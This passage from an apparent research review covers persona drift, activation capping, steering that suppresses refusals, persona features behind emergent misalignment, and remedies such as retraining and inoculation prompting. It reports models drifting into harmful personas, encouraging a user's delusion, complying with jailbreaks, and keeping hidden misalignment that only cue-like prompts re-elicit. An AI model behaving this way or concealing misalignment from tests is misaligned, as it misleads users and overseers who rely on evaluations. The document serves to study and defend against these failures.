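These conversations involved no training, so a new conversation would start without the drift. The drift was also partly reversible within a conversation. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. In one example, Qwen began as an insider-trading broker and moved back towards the assistant end after several ordinary requests for explanations.

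Some of the measured movement may reflect wording, because the researchers averaged the states over all the tokens in a reply. A tender or philosophical reply may share vocabulary with role-play even if the model still presents itself as an assistant. The simulated users may also have behaved differently from real people.

Drift was still related to harm. In another test, Qwen played a role in the first turn and received a harmful question in the second. The further its first reply was from the assistant end, the more often it answered harmfully. Across the models, the correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The kind of character also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel that was about equally far from the assistant.

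Some developers also train models on conversations about feelings and machine consciousness. Transcripts of long, intimate chats probably contain many replies that a model wrote after drifting, and SFT on these transcripts would teach a model to write such replies from the start. This could turn a temporary drift into a lasting change, but Lu and colleagues trained no models on such conversations. To test this, researchers could give the trained model and a matched control the same ordinary requests, then compare their positions on the axis from their shared starting model.

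### Activation capping

Steering pushes every state by the same amount, even when the model is already behaving normally. Activation capping intervenes only when the state falls below a chosen position $\tau$ on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0).$$

With the direction (0.6, 0.8) from before and $\tau$ = 5, the assistant average, (4, 5), has position 6.4. Because 6.4 − 5 is positive, the minimum is 0 and the state doesn't change. The state (2, 1) has position 2, so the minimum is −3 and the formula adds $3v$, or (1.8, 2.4). The new state is (3.8, 3.4), which has position 5. Only the part of the state along the axis has changed. The new position equals $\tau$ only if $v$ has length 1, and with the undivided difference (3, 4) the correction would overshoot.

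Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of positions in the replies they had used to map the roles. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. A 60% reduction from the starting rates above would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks working.

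They also replayed the user messages from several harmful conversations with capping switched on. In one, a user grew convinced that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. The uncapped model told the user, "You're touching the edges of something real". The capped model was more cautious about AI consciousness and didn't encourage the delusion.

Capping doesn't always stop a model from playing a character. In the insider-trading conversation, capped Qwen still took the broker's role, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. That would suit a game developer who wants a model to voice a villain without helping with unethical requests. This is only one example, and a cap could also make a character blander when it is meant to sound unlike an assistant.

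### Steering towards a compliant persona

The Assistant Axis had only a small effect on refusals, but another persona direction had a large one. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, compared the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B when told to be compliant and when told to be the opposite. They then steered each model towards compliance while it responded to 313 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage they refused.

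| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Steering towards compliance | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Same, with the refusal direction added at an earlier layer | 2.6 | 23.0 |
| Same, with the refusal direction added at two later layers | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| Same, with the compliant direction removed at a later layer | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Same, with a random direction removed at that later layer | 1.6 | 32.3 |

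Steering cut Llama's refusal rate from 97% to 2%, but only about 42% of its replies bypassed the safeguard. Another 56% were degenerate, meaning incoherent or only partly harmful. The steering was strong enough to damage the model's writing, so the drop in refusals was larger than the increase in usable harmful help.

Zhong and Li conclude that the models still compute a refusal signal, but the compliant persona stops later layers from expressing it. Adding the refusal direction helped only after the point where they had steered, which fits this account. In the control, removing a random direction didn't restore refusals.

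Some of the researchers' layer findings are less informative than they look. They added the compliant direction at layer 20 and treat its removal at the same layer as their strongest evidence, because this restored Llama's refusals to 96.8%. But removing a direction immediately after adding it mostly cancels the intervention. Removal at layer 18 had almost no effect, as expected, because that layer comes before the steering. The later removals are better evidence. Llama's refusals recovered to 85.9% with removal at layer 22 but only to 49.8% at layer 24, so the added direction seems to have had much of its effect between those layers.

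The compliant direction is only weakly opposed to the refusal direction. Their cosine similarity was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, where −1 means exact opposites and 0 means right angles. A strong push along the compliant direction could still have cancelled part of the refusal signal. Both directions were nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis, so a model could move away from its default persona without much change along the refusal direction. This fits the cases in earlier sections where training changed a model's manner but not its refusals.

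These experiments don't prove that fine-tuning weakens refusals in the same way. An experimenter who steers a model chooses the direction, strength and layer, and can push the state further than any ordinary text would. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model in whatever way lowers the loss, and may never move the state along the compliant direction. It could instead make the model less likely to open with a refusal, or weaken the refusal signal. To find out, researchers would need to measure the compliant direction in a fine-tuned model and its matched control, then test whether removing it restores the refusals lost in training.

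### Refusals and claims to have a mind

Training a model to say that it is conscious might weaken its refusals if the two behaviours share an internal direction. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* examines this link in Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2. The researchers found a consciousness direction by comparing replies that affirmed consciousness with replies that denied it, using a dataset from Chua and colleagues. They asked the models to rate their own consciousness, agency and similar qualities from 0 to 10. The average rating was 2.17 normally, 4.77 after they removed the refusal direction, and 7.04 when they steered the models towards claiming consciousness.

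The harmful requests used to find the refusal direction might have involved claims about AI minds. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, an earlier version of this experiment, checked for this by having another model label the 260 requests. It concluded that training against malicious use had suppressed mind claims as a side effect.

The models' ratings of other things rose as well. After consciousness steering, the average rating for technological objects rose from 1.88 to 6.82, and the models' ratings of themselves stayed close to their ratings of chatbots in general. Ratings of humans, which began at 7.00, barely changed. The interventions may have made the models more likely to attribute minds to almost anything, or just more likely to give high ratings, without creating a specific belief about themselves.

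The researchers also measured the angle between the refusal and consciousness directions in Llama 3 8B. The average angle rose from 94° before post-training to 100° after it, where 90° would mean no overlap. Post-training therefore seems to have made refusing and claiming consciousness slightly more opposed, but the overlap is small. The researchers say that future work must test whether claims of consciousness cause the other changes.

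The experiment gives someone training a companion model a reason to test its refusals, but little reason to expect them to collapse. The main tests of the consciousness-steered models covered beliefs and reasoning, not harmful requests.

### Persona features and broad misalignment

The directions so far came from contrasts that researchers chose in advance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI searched more widely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to describe each internal state as a combination of a few directions, or features, from a large set. Theirs learned 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's pre-training data.

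"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" compared the average strength of each feature inside GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. It then tested the 1,000 features that had risen most by adding each to the model's activations or subtracting it from them. Ten of them strongly affected emergent misalignment. The strongest was named "toxic persona" because it was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made such answers less common. It was also strongly active on jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona.

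This is good evidence that training on bad advice changes a model partly by strengthening characters it learned about in pre-training. Some reasoning models that the researchers had rewarded for bad answers also mentioned such characters in their written reasoning, including "AntiGPT" and "DAN".

Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, two concern fiction more generally, and one is active on reflective first-person prose. Brooding monologues might activate these features, but that wouldn't show that training on such monologues causes misalignment. A feature that is active while a model reads a text doesn't necessarily become stronger after training on it, and the researchers trained on bad advice and code, not fiction or monologues. They also chose the ten features because steering with them produced misalignment, which doesn't show what ordinary activity in those features does.

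In 2025, Anthropic researchers developed a related tool called persona vectors. According to Lu and colleagues, the method uses the description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter or invent facts, to extract a direction that researchers can use to monitor or steer the trait, and it can detect shifts caused by fine-tuning. Unlike with a sparse autoencoder, researchers must name the trait first, so they could miss a change that nobody expected.

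In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a persona vector for evil as a warning system for misalignment. They saved four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters at intervals during training on three datasets, producing 468 versions. They counted a version as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. A monitor based on the evil vector missed 3.7% of the dangerous versions and raised a false alarm on 25.5% of the safe ones. Their own monitor, which combined seven traits including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and raised a false alarm on 2.0% of the safe ones.

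Their matched control shows why false alarms occur. They trained one copy of each model on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports and another on harmless answers to the same questions. The harmless answers moved the internal state 72% as far as the dangerous ones in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen. Yet the models trained on harmless answers gave misaligned replies at most 0.46% of the time, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for those trained on dangerous answers. A large internal shift after training on dark dialogue is therefore not evidence of harm by itself, because a matched harmless control may shift nearly as much.

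The seven-trait monitor also had to be trained on examples of dangerous training. It failed on models that were already misaligned before fine-tuning, so a developer fine-tuning someone else's villain model could not rely on it.

### Screening training data

One way to predict a shift before training is to run each example reply through the untrained model, measure its position along the direction for a trait such as cruelty, and compare it with the model's own reply to the same prompt. If the examples consistently lie further towards cruelty, training on them will probably move the model that way. Nghiem and colleagues say that the persona-vector researchers used their directions both to monitor and to predict such shifts.

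Most of the other evidence concerns signals that appear only once training has begun. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples and found that the toxic persona feature was more sensitive than their behavioural test. The feature rose clearly when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

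Nghiem and colleagues found less advance warning. In 24 training runs that became dangerous, their monitor first raised an alarm before the behavioural test did in four, at the same time in 16 and later in four. The monitor uses fewer resources than repeatedly sampling and grading answers.

Nadaf tried to forecast the effect of training on a dataset by calculating how the first step alone would change Qwen2.5 14B's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones. Across groups of questions, the forecasts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far training actually moved the model. However, they mainly predicted which questions any training would affect most. The forecast was higher for ordinary chat data than for insecure code, so a developer using it to choose between the two would have wrongly picked the insecure code.

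The method did better when comparing two datasets that contained the same insecure code. The reading was higher when users hadn't asked for insecure code than when they wanted it for teaching, and this held in 69% of question groups. But the difference was only about 7% of the reading the two datasets shared, and the models' answers after training didn't show the expected difference.

Screening may therefore help a developer compare two versions of a dark dataset, such as one with cruel lines and one without, but it can't yet establish that a single dataset is safe. Screening with a trait direction might also overestimate the risk of a villain's speech that the user openly asked for.

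### Does fine-tuning use these directions?

Nadaf tested this for bad advice by blocking a set of persona directions while the model trained. He had extracted them from Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful training. Blocking them reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

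This is stronger evidence than steering alone because it shows that fine-tuning depended on a structure already in the model. But the block also removed the bad advice that the training was meant to teach, so it may have stopped the model from learning to be any kind of reckless speaker, not just kept one lesson from spreading.

Timing also mattered. When Nadaf removed the directions after training had finished, misalignment fell by only about a third. Fine-tuning may use a direction to learn a behaviour and then store much of that behaviour elsewhere. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that blocking selected features during fine-tuning suppressed misalignment at first, but with longer training it returned by a route the block didn't cover. A direction can therefore be the easiest way for training to produce a change, but not the only way.

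The persona directions overlapped with a version of the Assistant Axis (average cosine similarity 0.565). When Nadaf removed the overlap and repeated the experiment, the rate was again 0.0%. So losing the assistant persona and becoming malicious are related but distinct changes in this model. The same may be true of a gloomy persona, but Nadaf tested only one model and no existential dialogue.

### Persona-model collapse

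Evidence from persona features suggests that harmful training makes some characters more prominent and leaves the others intact. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that training can also damage the model's ability to keep characters apart. Both accounts could be true, but they predict different results when the model is asked to play a kind nurse. The model should still play the nurse well if training has only made a villain more prominent, but more crudely and less consistently if training has also damaged its ability to keep characters apart.

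The researchers trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models on insecure code, and trained matched controls on secure code. Each model then answered a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters, ten times per question. After insecure-code training, the models gave the highest or lowest rating much more often. GPT-4o did so 73% of the time, compared with 19% before training and 48% for the control.

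Moral robustness, or consistency within a role, fell by an average of 75% in the insecure-code models and 60% in the controls, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general. However, the controls' ratings mostly shifted between neighbouring values, while the insecure-code models' ratings more often jumped by two points or more.

The differences between characters' average answers grew by 70%, which seems to contradict the hypothesis. If the model were losing its ability to tell characters apart, their answers should become more alike. The researchers attribute the growth to the extreme ratings, which can widen the gaps between characters even while each one becomes less nuanced. That is plausible, but it means that "collapse" refers to a loss of subtlety and consistency, not to all characters becoming the same.

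Incompetence is an unlikely cause. The insecure-code models showed no clear loss on an academic exam, and GPT-4o made no mistakes in 300 attempts at a lookup task with the same answer format. Playing a villain doesn't fully explain the results either. The original models rated care and fairness low when they played toxic characters, while the insecure-code models, answering without a role, mostly rated both high.

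The internal evidence is weaker. The researchers gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 character descriptions and measured how many directions its states effectively varied along. If $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along direction $i$, this number is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The measure is 2 when two directions have equal variation, and about 1.05 when one has 39 times as much variation as the other. Moving every character equally towards malice wouldn't change it, so a fall indicates something more than a uniform shift. In the last layer of the insecure-code model, the measure was 10.5% lower than in the original model, a fall about 7 percentage points larger than the control's. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra fall was 0.52 percentage points, and each condition had one training run.

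Tang and colleagues' model improved at role-play as the share of villains in its training data rose, so training on villains doesn't necessarily make a model worse at playing characters, although the two studies measured role-play differently. A developer who trains on dark dialogue can check for collapse by asking the model and its matched control to play several unrelated characters, such as a nurse, a judge and a clown, and repeating each question. If all the characters become crude or inconsistent in the dark-dialogue model but not in the control, the damage extends beyond the default persona.

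## Ways to reverse or prevent the changes

If fine-tuning changes a model in unwanted ways, a developer can try to repair the model or retrain it with safeguards that prevent the changes. Most research on either approach uses models trained on bad advice or insecure code rather than dark dialogue, and measures misaligned answers more often than refusals or resistance to jailbreaks.

If developers fine-tuned a model with LoRA and kept the adapter separate, they can restore the original model exactly by removing the adapter. But this also removes the behavior they wanted to add, so a game developer would lose the villain's voice along with the unwanted changes. The other remedies are meant to keep some of what the model learned.

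### Retraining on good examples

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps, or 140 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to one ambiguous case. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same work, gives 30 steps, or 120 examples. Both totals are about 2% of the number of insecure code examples.

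Retraining on correct health advice instead of secure code also reduced misalignment, to 0.5% of answers after 35 steps. However, by the end this model wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original field undoes the first training more fully, while other data mainly stops its effects from spreading. If that also holds for dialogue, a developer who wants to remove a model's cruelty should train it on kind replies to the prompts from the first training. A developer who wants to keep a villain's voice but protect the model's other behaviour might do better with good advice on unrelated topics.

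To test recovery, Wang and colleagues sampled answers to open-ended questions and had another model grade them. They also tested for a broader set of misaligned behaviours. All of these became less common, but some hadn't returned to their original rates after 180 steps of retraining. The researchers caution that light retraining may not fix every harmful behaviour as easily.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case from MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose models had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. Later safety training removed the misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents.

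Steering can also suppress misalignment without further training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single persona features in misaligned open models and brought their misalignment rates back to near the original levels. In OpenAI's tests, steering almost completely suppressed misalignment in the insecure-code model but not in a model trained on bad legal information. Like activation capping, steering has to run whenever someone uses the model.

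### Retraining on optimistic text about AI

Some researchers suspect that models learn to behave badly partly from pessimistic writing about AI. In a forum post, Tennant, Timm and colleagues tested whether optimistic writing could have the opposite effect. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 2,752 medical questions with dangerous answers. When asked for its thoughts on people and AIs, the resulting model called humans "temporary and insignificant". They then trained it for four passes on questions and answers made from six optimistic essays and posts about AI, including Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Its misaligned answers and factual errors fell to about their original levels.

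A reader objected that the experiment lacked a control. Any further training might have made the model forget the bad medical advice, whether or not the new text was about AI. Testing this would require training another copy of the misaligned model on the same number of question-and-answer pairs about something unrelated, such as gardening, for four passes with the same settings. If that copy recovered equally well, the optimistic content would be unnecessary. Training a third copy on pessimistic answers to the same questions about AI would show whether the stance of the text matters.

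OpenAI's health-advice result makes the objection more plausible, because text unrelated to AI nearly repaired GPT-4o. But Llama started with different damage, so the result may not apply to it. Tennant and colleagues list as an open question whether other datasets would work as well.

Their tests also used a system prompt telling the model it was an uncensored AI that must do the user's will, so they didn't measure its default persona. In one published answer, the retrained model still wrote about "who truly holds the reins of power". One answer is weak evidence, but a model's misalignment score could return to normal before its manner does.

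### Mixing in general data

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods meant to prevent emergent misalignment during training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on insecure code and on bad medical, legal and security advice, using 5,400 examples of each. The table shows their results as percentages, averaged over the four datasets.

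| Protection during training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained field | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| 5% general data, chosen at random | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| 5% general data, chosen by score | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Steering towards "evil" during training | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |

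The middle column shows how much of the taught behaviour the model kept. For a model trained to play a villain, the equivalent would be how well it still played the part. Each result comes from one training run per dataset, so the small differences between the best methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

Mixing in general data kept the taught behaviour and still prevented most of the spread. The added data, about 270 examples per dataset, were answers to harmless requests. To choose the most useful ones, Kaczér and colleagues compared each answer's average loss per token in the aligned model, $L_a$, with its average loss in several deliberately misaligned models, $L_m$. They ranked the answers by

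$$s=\frac{L_m-L_a}{L_a+\varepsilon},$$

where the small constant $\varepsilon$ stops answers with an unusually low $L_a$ from dominating the ranking. If $L_a$ is 1.0 for two answers and $L_m$ is 1.5 for the first and 1.1 for the second, the first ranks higher. It is the kind of answer that an aligned model writes readily and a misaligned one doesn't, so training on it works against a misaligned character.

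Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, which the researchers removed because they made the model's replies to general questions less coherent. The researchers didn't test refusals of harmful requests. A developer who wants to protect refusals should probably include some in the training mix, as Ibrahim and colleagues did in their warmth training.

### Penalising distance from the original model

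Another method adds a penalty to the usual training loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\theta)+\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0).$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the current and original models' predictions on the training examples. Kaczér and colleagues set the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, to 0.1. With LoRA, switching the adapter off gives the original model's predictions, which avoids keeping a second model in memory.

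The penalty reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 18.8% to 1.6% and kept the model's writing coherent, but it also removed almost half of the taught behaviour. To test whether the penalty would also obstruct harmless training, the researchers taught the model algebra with swapped operators, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Accuracy on the three versions of this task was 30% to 38% after ordinary training, but only 0% or 1% with the penalty.

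The penalty did much less harm on more realistic tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. Reinforcement learning on mathematics reached 87.7% with the penalty and 90.7% without it. The penalty seems to hinder learning most when the desired behaviour contradicts what the model already does. That could be a problem for dark dialogue, because a chat model that normally denies having feelings would be penalised for learning to lament its own end. Zhao and colleagues' role-play method applies its penalty only to the riskiest lines, which leaves the model freer to learn the rest.

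The protection may not last through later training either. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others in which misalignment spread after a little further training without the penalty.

Steering the model towards an "evil" direction during training gave the lowest rate of misaligned answers. It works because the steering already supplies the trait, so training changes the weights less in that direction. But with reinforcement learning on mathematics, accuracy stayed at about 66%, its level before training, or fell to 38% with stronger steering. Penalising movement along a trait direction has also failed, according to Nadaf, because training expressed the trait along other directions. His own method, which blocked the persona directions completely, still worked after a second pass through the data.

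### Supplying an innocent reason

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training data that requests the unwanted behaviour, then removes it after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried it on a harmless problem. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added to every example. Without that instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

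Tan and colleagues attribute this to the instruction making the Spanish less surprising. A model told to speak Spanish already gives Spanish words a higher probability, so the loss does less to make it speak Spanish in general. Nothing in the prompt makes the capitals more likely, so the model learns to use them in general.

Fine-tuning with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, from data on cheating at tasks, and from answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The answers about tastes contained nothing harmful, and similar answers expressing popular tastes caused no emergent misalignment. This is relevant to dark dialogue because it shows that training on an odd character can have some effect on a model even when the character says nothing harmful.

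The prompt's wording matters. One saying that the model's code often had subtle errors worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention the errors failed. In Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, the "evil" prompt reduced misaligned answers only from 18.8% to 11.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model, though it worked better in the 32-billion-parameter one.

For dark dialogue, the inoculation prompt could be a system prompt saying that the model is playing a despairing ghost in a story. Ideally, the model would still answer a user's question about trains as usual, but it might act like the ghost again whenever a prompt resembles that instruction.

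### Difficult users and calm replies

Persona conditioning changes the training conversations. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (June 2026) observes that users in empathetic datasets are usually pleasant, so the assistant is nearly always both warm and compliant. Training may then teach the model that warmth and compliance go together. If the users are blunt and sceptical instead, the example replies can be warm without going along with everything.

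In the study's first experiment, training on existing conversations with disagreeable users helped Llama 3.1 8B most, cutting the share of direct harmful requests it failed to refuse from 94.3% to 51.3%. The other three models improved less. On the study's other test, which includes attack-style prompts, the four models' rates fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points.

In its second experiment, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* made only the users in the conversations blunter. The models recovered much of the safety lost in ordinary warmth training, but two of the four became less warm than they were before training. Adding calm, friendly replies made all four warmer than they were before training and kept the safety gains, but lowered their scores on the academic exam MMLU by 1.5 to 3.9 points.

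A third experiment applied the method to 1,000 mental-health conversations. All four models did better on both safety tests than they did after training on warmer versions of the same source data. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was significant for two models on direct requests and for three on the other test.

The researchers chose low agreeableness after comparing ten sets of conversations on Llama, using the same benchmark of direct requests, so Llama's large improvement is weaker evidence than the results from the other three models. The method may suit a companion that deals with angry or despairing users, but nobody has shown that it protects a model that is itself trained to voice despair.

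### Remedies that hide misalignment

Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI and has worked on many of the emergent misalignment studies, argues that common remedies may hide misalignment without removing it. In an interview published by Qureshi (2026), he describes models that passed ordinary tests after such remedies but often became misaligned again when a prompt resembled the original training.

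In one test of this, Dubiński and colleagues, including Evans, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. The misaligned answers weren't limited to recipes. For example, a model trained this way might suggest stealing cargo from ships when asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

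The table compares ordinary prompts with prompts that share something with the training data. The last row is an average over five models trained on different kinds of bad advice, from *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026).

| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, prompts resembling training |
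|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% good chat replies | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Same mixture | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat replies | GPT-4o | about 0.1% | 0.41% |
| Users ask for insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
| Inoculation prompt with bad advice | Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2% | 48.1% |

The mixing results strongly support Evans's objection. The prompt that brought the misalignment back only asked for the answer as a Python string, and each result for the mixture is an average of at least three training runs. A developer who asked only ordinary questions would have thought the added data had solved the problem.

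Retraining worked much better. After retraining on 10,000 good replies, the model gave misaligned answers under the coding prompt less than once in 200 times, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. This supports retraining as a repair when there is plenty of data. OpenAI's figures for retraining on about 120 examples come from tests without cues like the coding prompt, so they may overstate how complete that repair was.

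When GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate reason, it still gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions presented as material for a class. In GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%. The original insecure-code experiments had seemed to show that a legitimate request prevented emergent misalignment. By analogy, a model trained on a villain's dialogue that is openly framed as fiction may behave normally in ordinary conversations but express the villain's values in any conversation that sounds like the start of a story.

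The 48.1% in the last row needs more caution because Kwon and colleagues got it by giving the models the training prompt, which asks for a malicious assistant, so some of the answers may have just followed that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues provide better evidence. They had inoculated GPT-4.1 against misalignment from insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers even when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." The same prompt did not cause misaligned answers in the original GPT-4.1 or in a model trained on secure code.

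Triggers can also be hard to guess. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the format of the biographical answers, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced that rate to almost zero in most runs, but giving the same instruction at test time raised it to nearly 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also made the model call itself Hitler in many replies, and "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so 90% of the time in some runs and never in others. A different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers, so the outcome depends heavily on wording.

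Newer forms of inoculation have a similar weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented word in the training prompts to mark bad behaviour. On questions unlike the training data, the misalignment rate rose from 0.17 without a cue to 0.27 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox and 0.37 when it mentioned quarantine. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes pairing clean training examples with neutral, unrelated and opposite prompts, so that fewer prompts can act as triggers. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes a different method with the same aim.

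Training a model on its own answers also helps. In one test, models were trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When later given the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies 11.6% of the time if it had been trained on its own answers and 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also lowered the rate. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it was 3.1% after training on answers with their reasoning and 6.3% after training on the same answers without it.

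Dubiński and colleagues still consider these remedies worthwhile, since they often reduce misalignment even when a trigger is present. A game developer wants some dependence on context, because the villain should appear when a player asks for him, but triggers the developer didn't choose are a danger. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test KL penalties or low-agreeableness conditioning, so it isn't known whether these leave similar effects.

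### Checks for what remains

Testing the model on new questions is a useful start, especially on tasks in which it can act, because MacDiarmid and colleagues found misalignment in such tasks after it had disappeared from chat tests. If the true rate of misaligned answers is 0.41%, a tester needs about 730 independent replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Those replies should cover many questions, because the remaining misalignment in the retrained GPT-4o was concentrated in two of the eight questions.

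The prompts most likely to reveal a hidden effect are those that resemble the training data. Someone who has trained a model on monologues by a dying machine could ask ordinary questions under several conditions:

- with the system prompt used in training
- with a system prompt that says the opposite, such as "Never speak about death"
- after an opening line typical of the dataset
- in the dataset's layout but on a cheerful subject
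- with one related word added, such as a request for train times to a funeral

The original model and the matched control should receive the same prompts, because a gloomy system prompt can draw gloomy answers from any model. Testers should also repeat the harmful requests and jailbreaks under these conditions, since Su and colleagues' models with a hidden trigger refused nearly all malicious requests when the trigger was absent. Developers who built the dataset are better placed to run these tests than outsiders, who are unlikely to guess the right cues without seeing the data.

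Measurements inside the model can help choose which prompts to try. Kwon and colleagues recorded a model's internal state just before it began to reply, and compared it with the average state $\mu$ at the same point in the inoculated training examples. A test prompt $t$ gets the score

$$a_t=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\cos\big(h(q,t),\mu\big),$$

where $h(q,t)$ is the state after the model has read question $q$ under that prompt, and $Q$ is a set of questions. A high score means that the prompt puts the model in a state like the one it was in during training.

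The rank correlation between this score and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.77 in the 14-billion-parameter version. For a measure based only on the prompts' textual similarity, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51. A developer could therefore score thousands of prompts without generating any replies, then test only the highest-ranked ones. The study covers one family of models, and a correlation doesn't prove that the internal state causes the misaligned answers.

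This method needs the original training examples, or at least the inoculation prompt. A tester who has neither might try activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal states in words. Evans told Qureshi that the oracles might recognise a malicious trigger once it is active, but he is less optimistic that they could find an inactive one or work out what sets it off.
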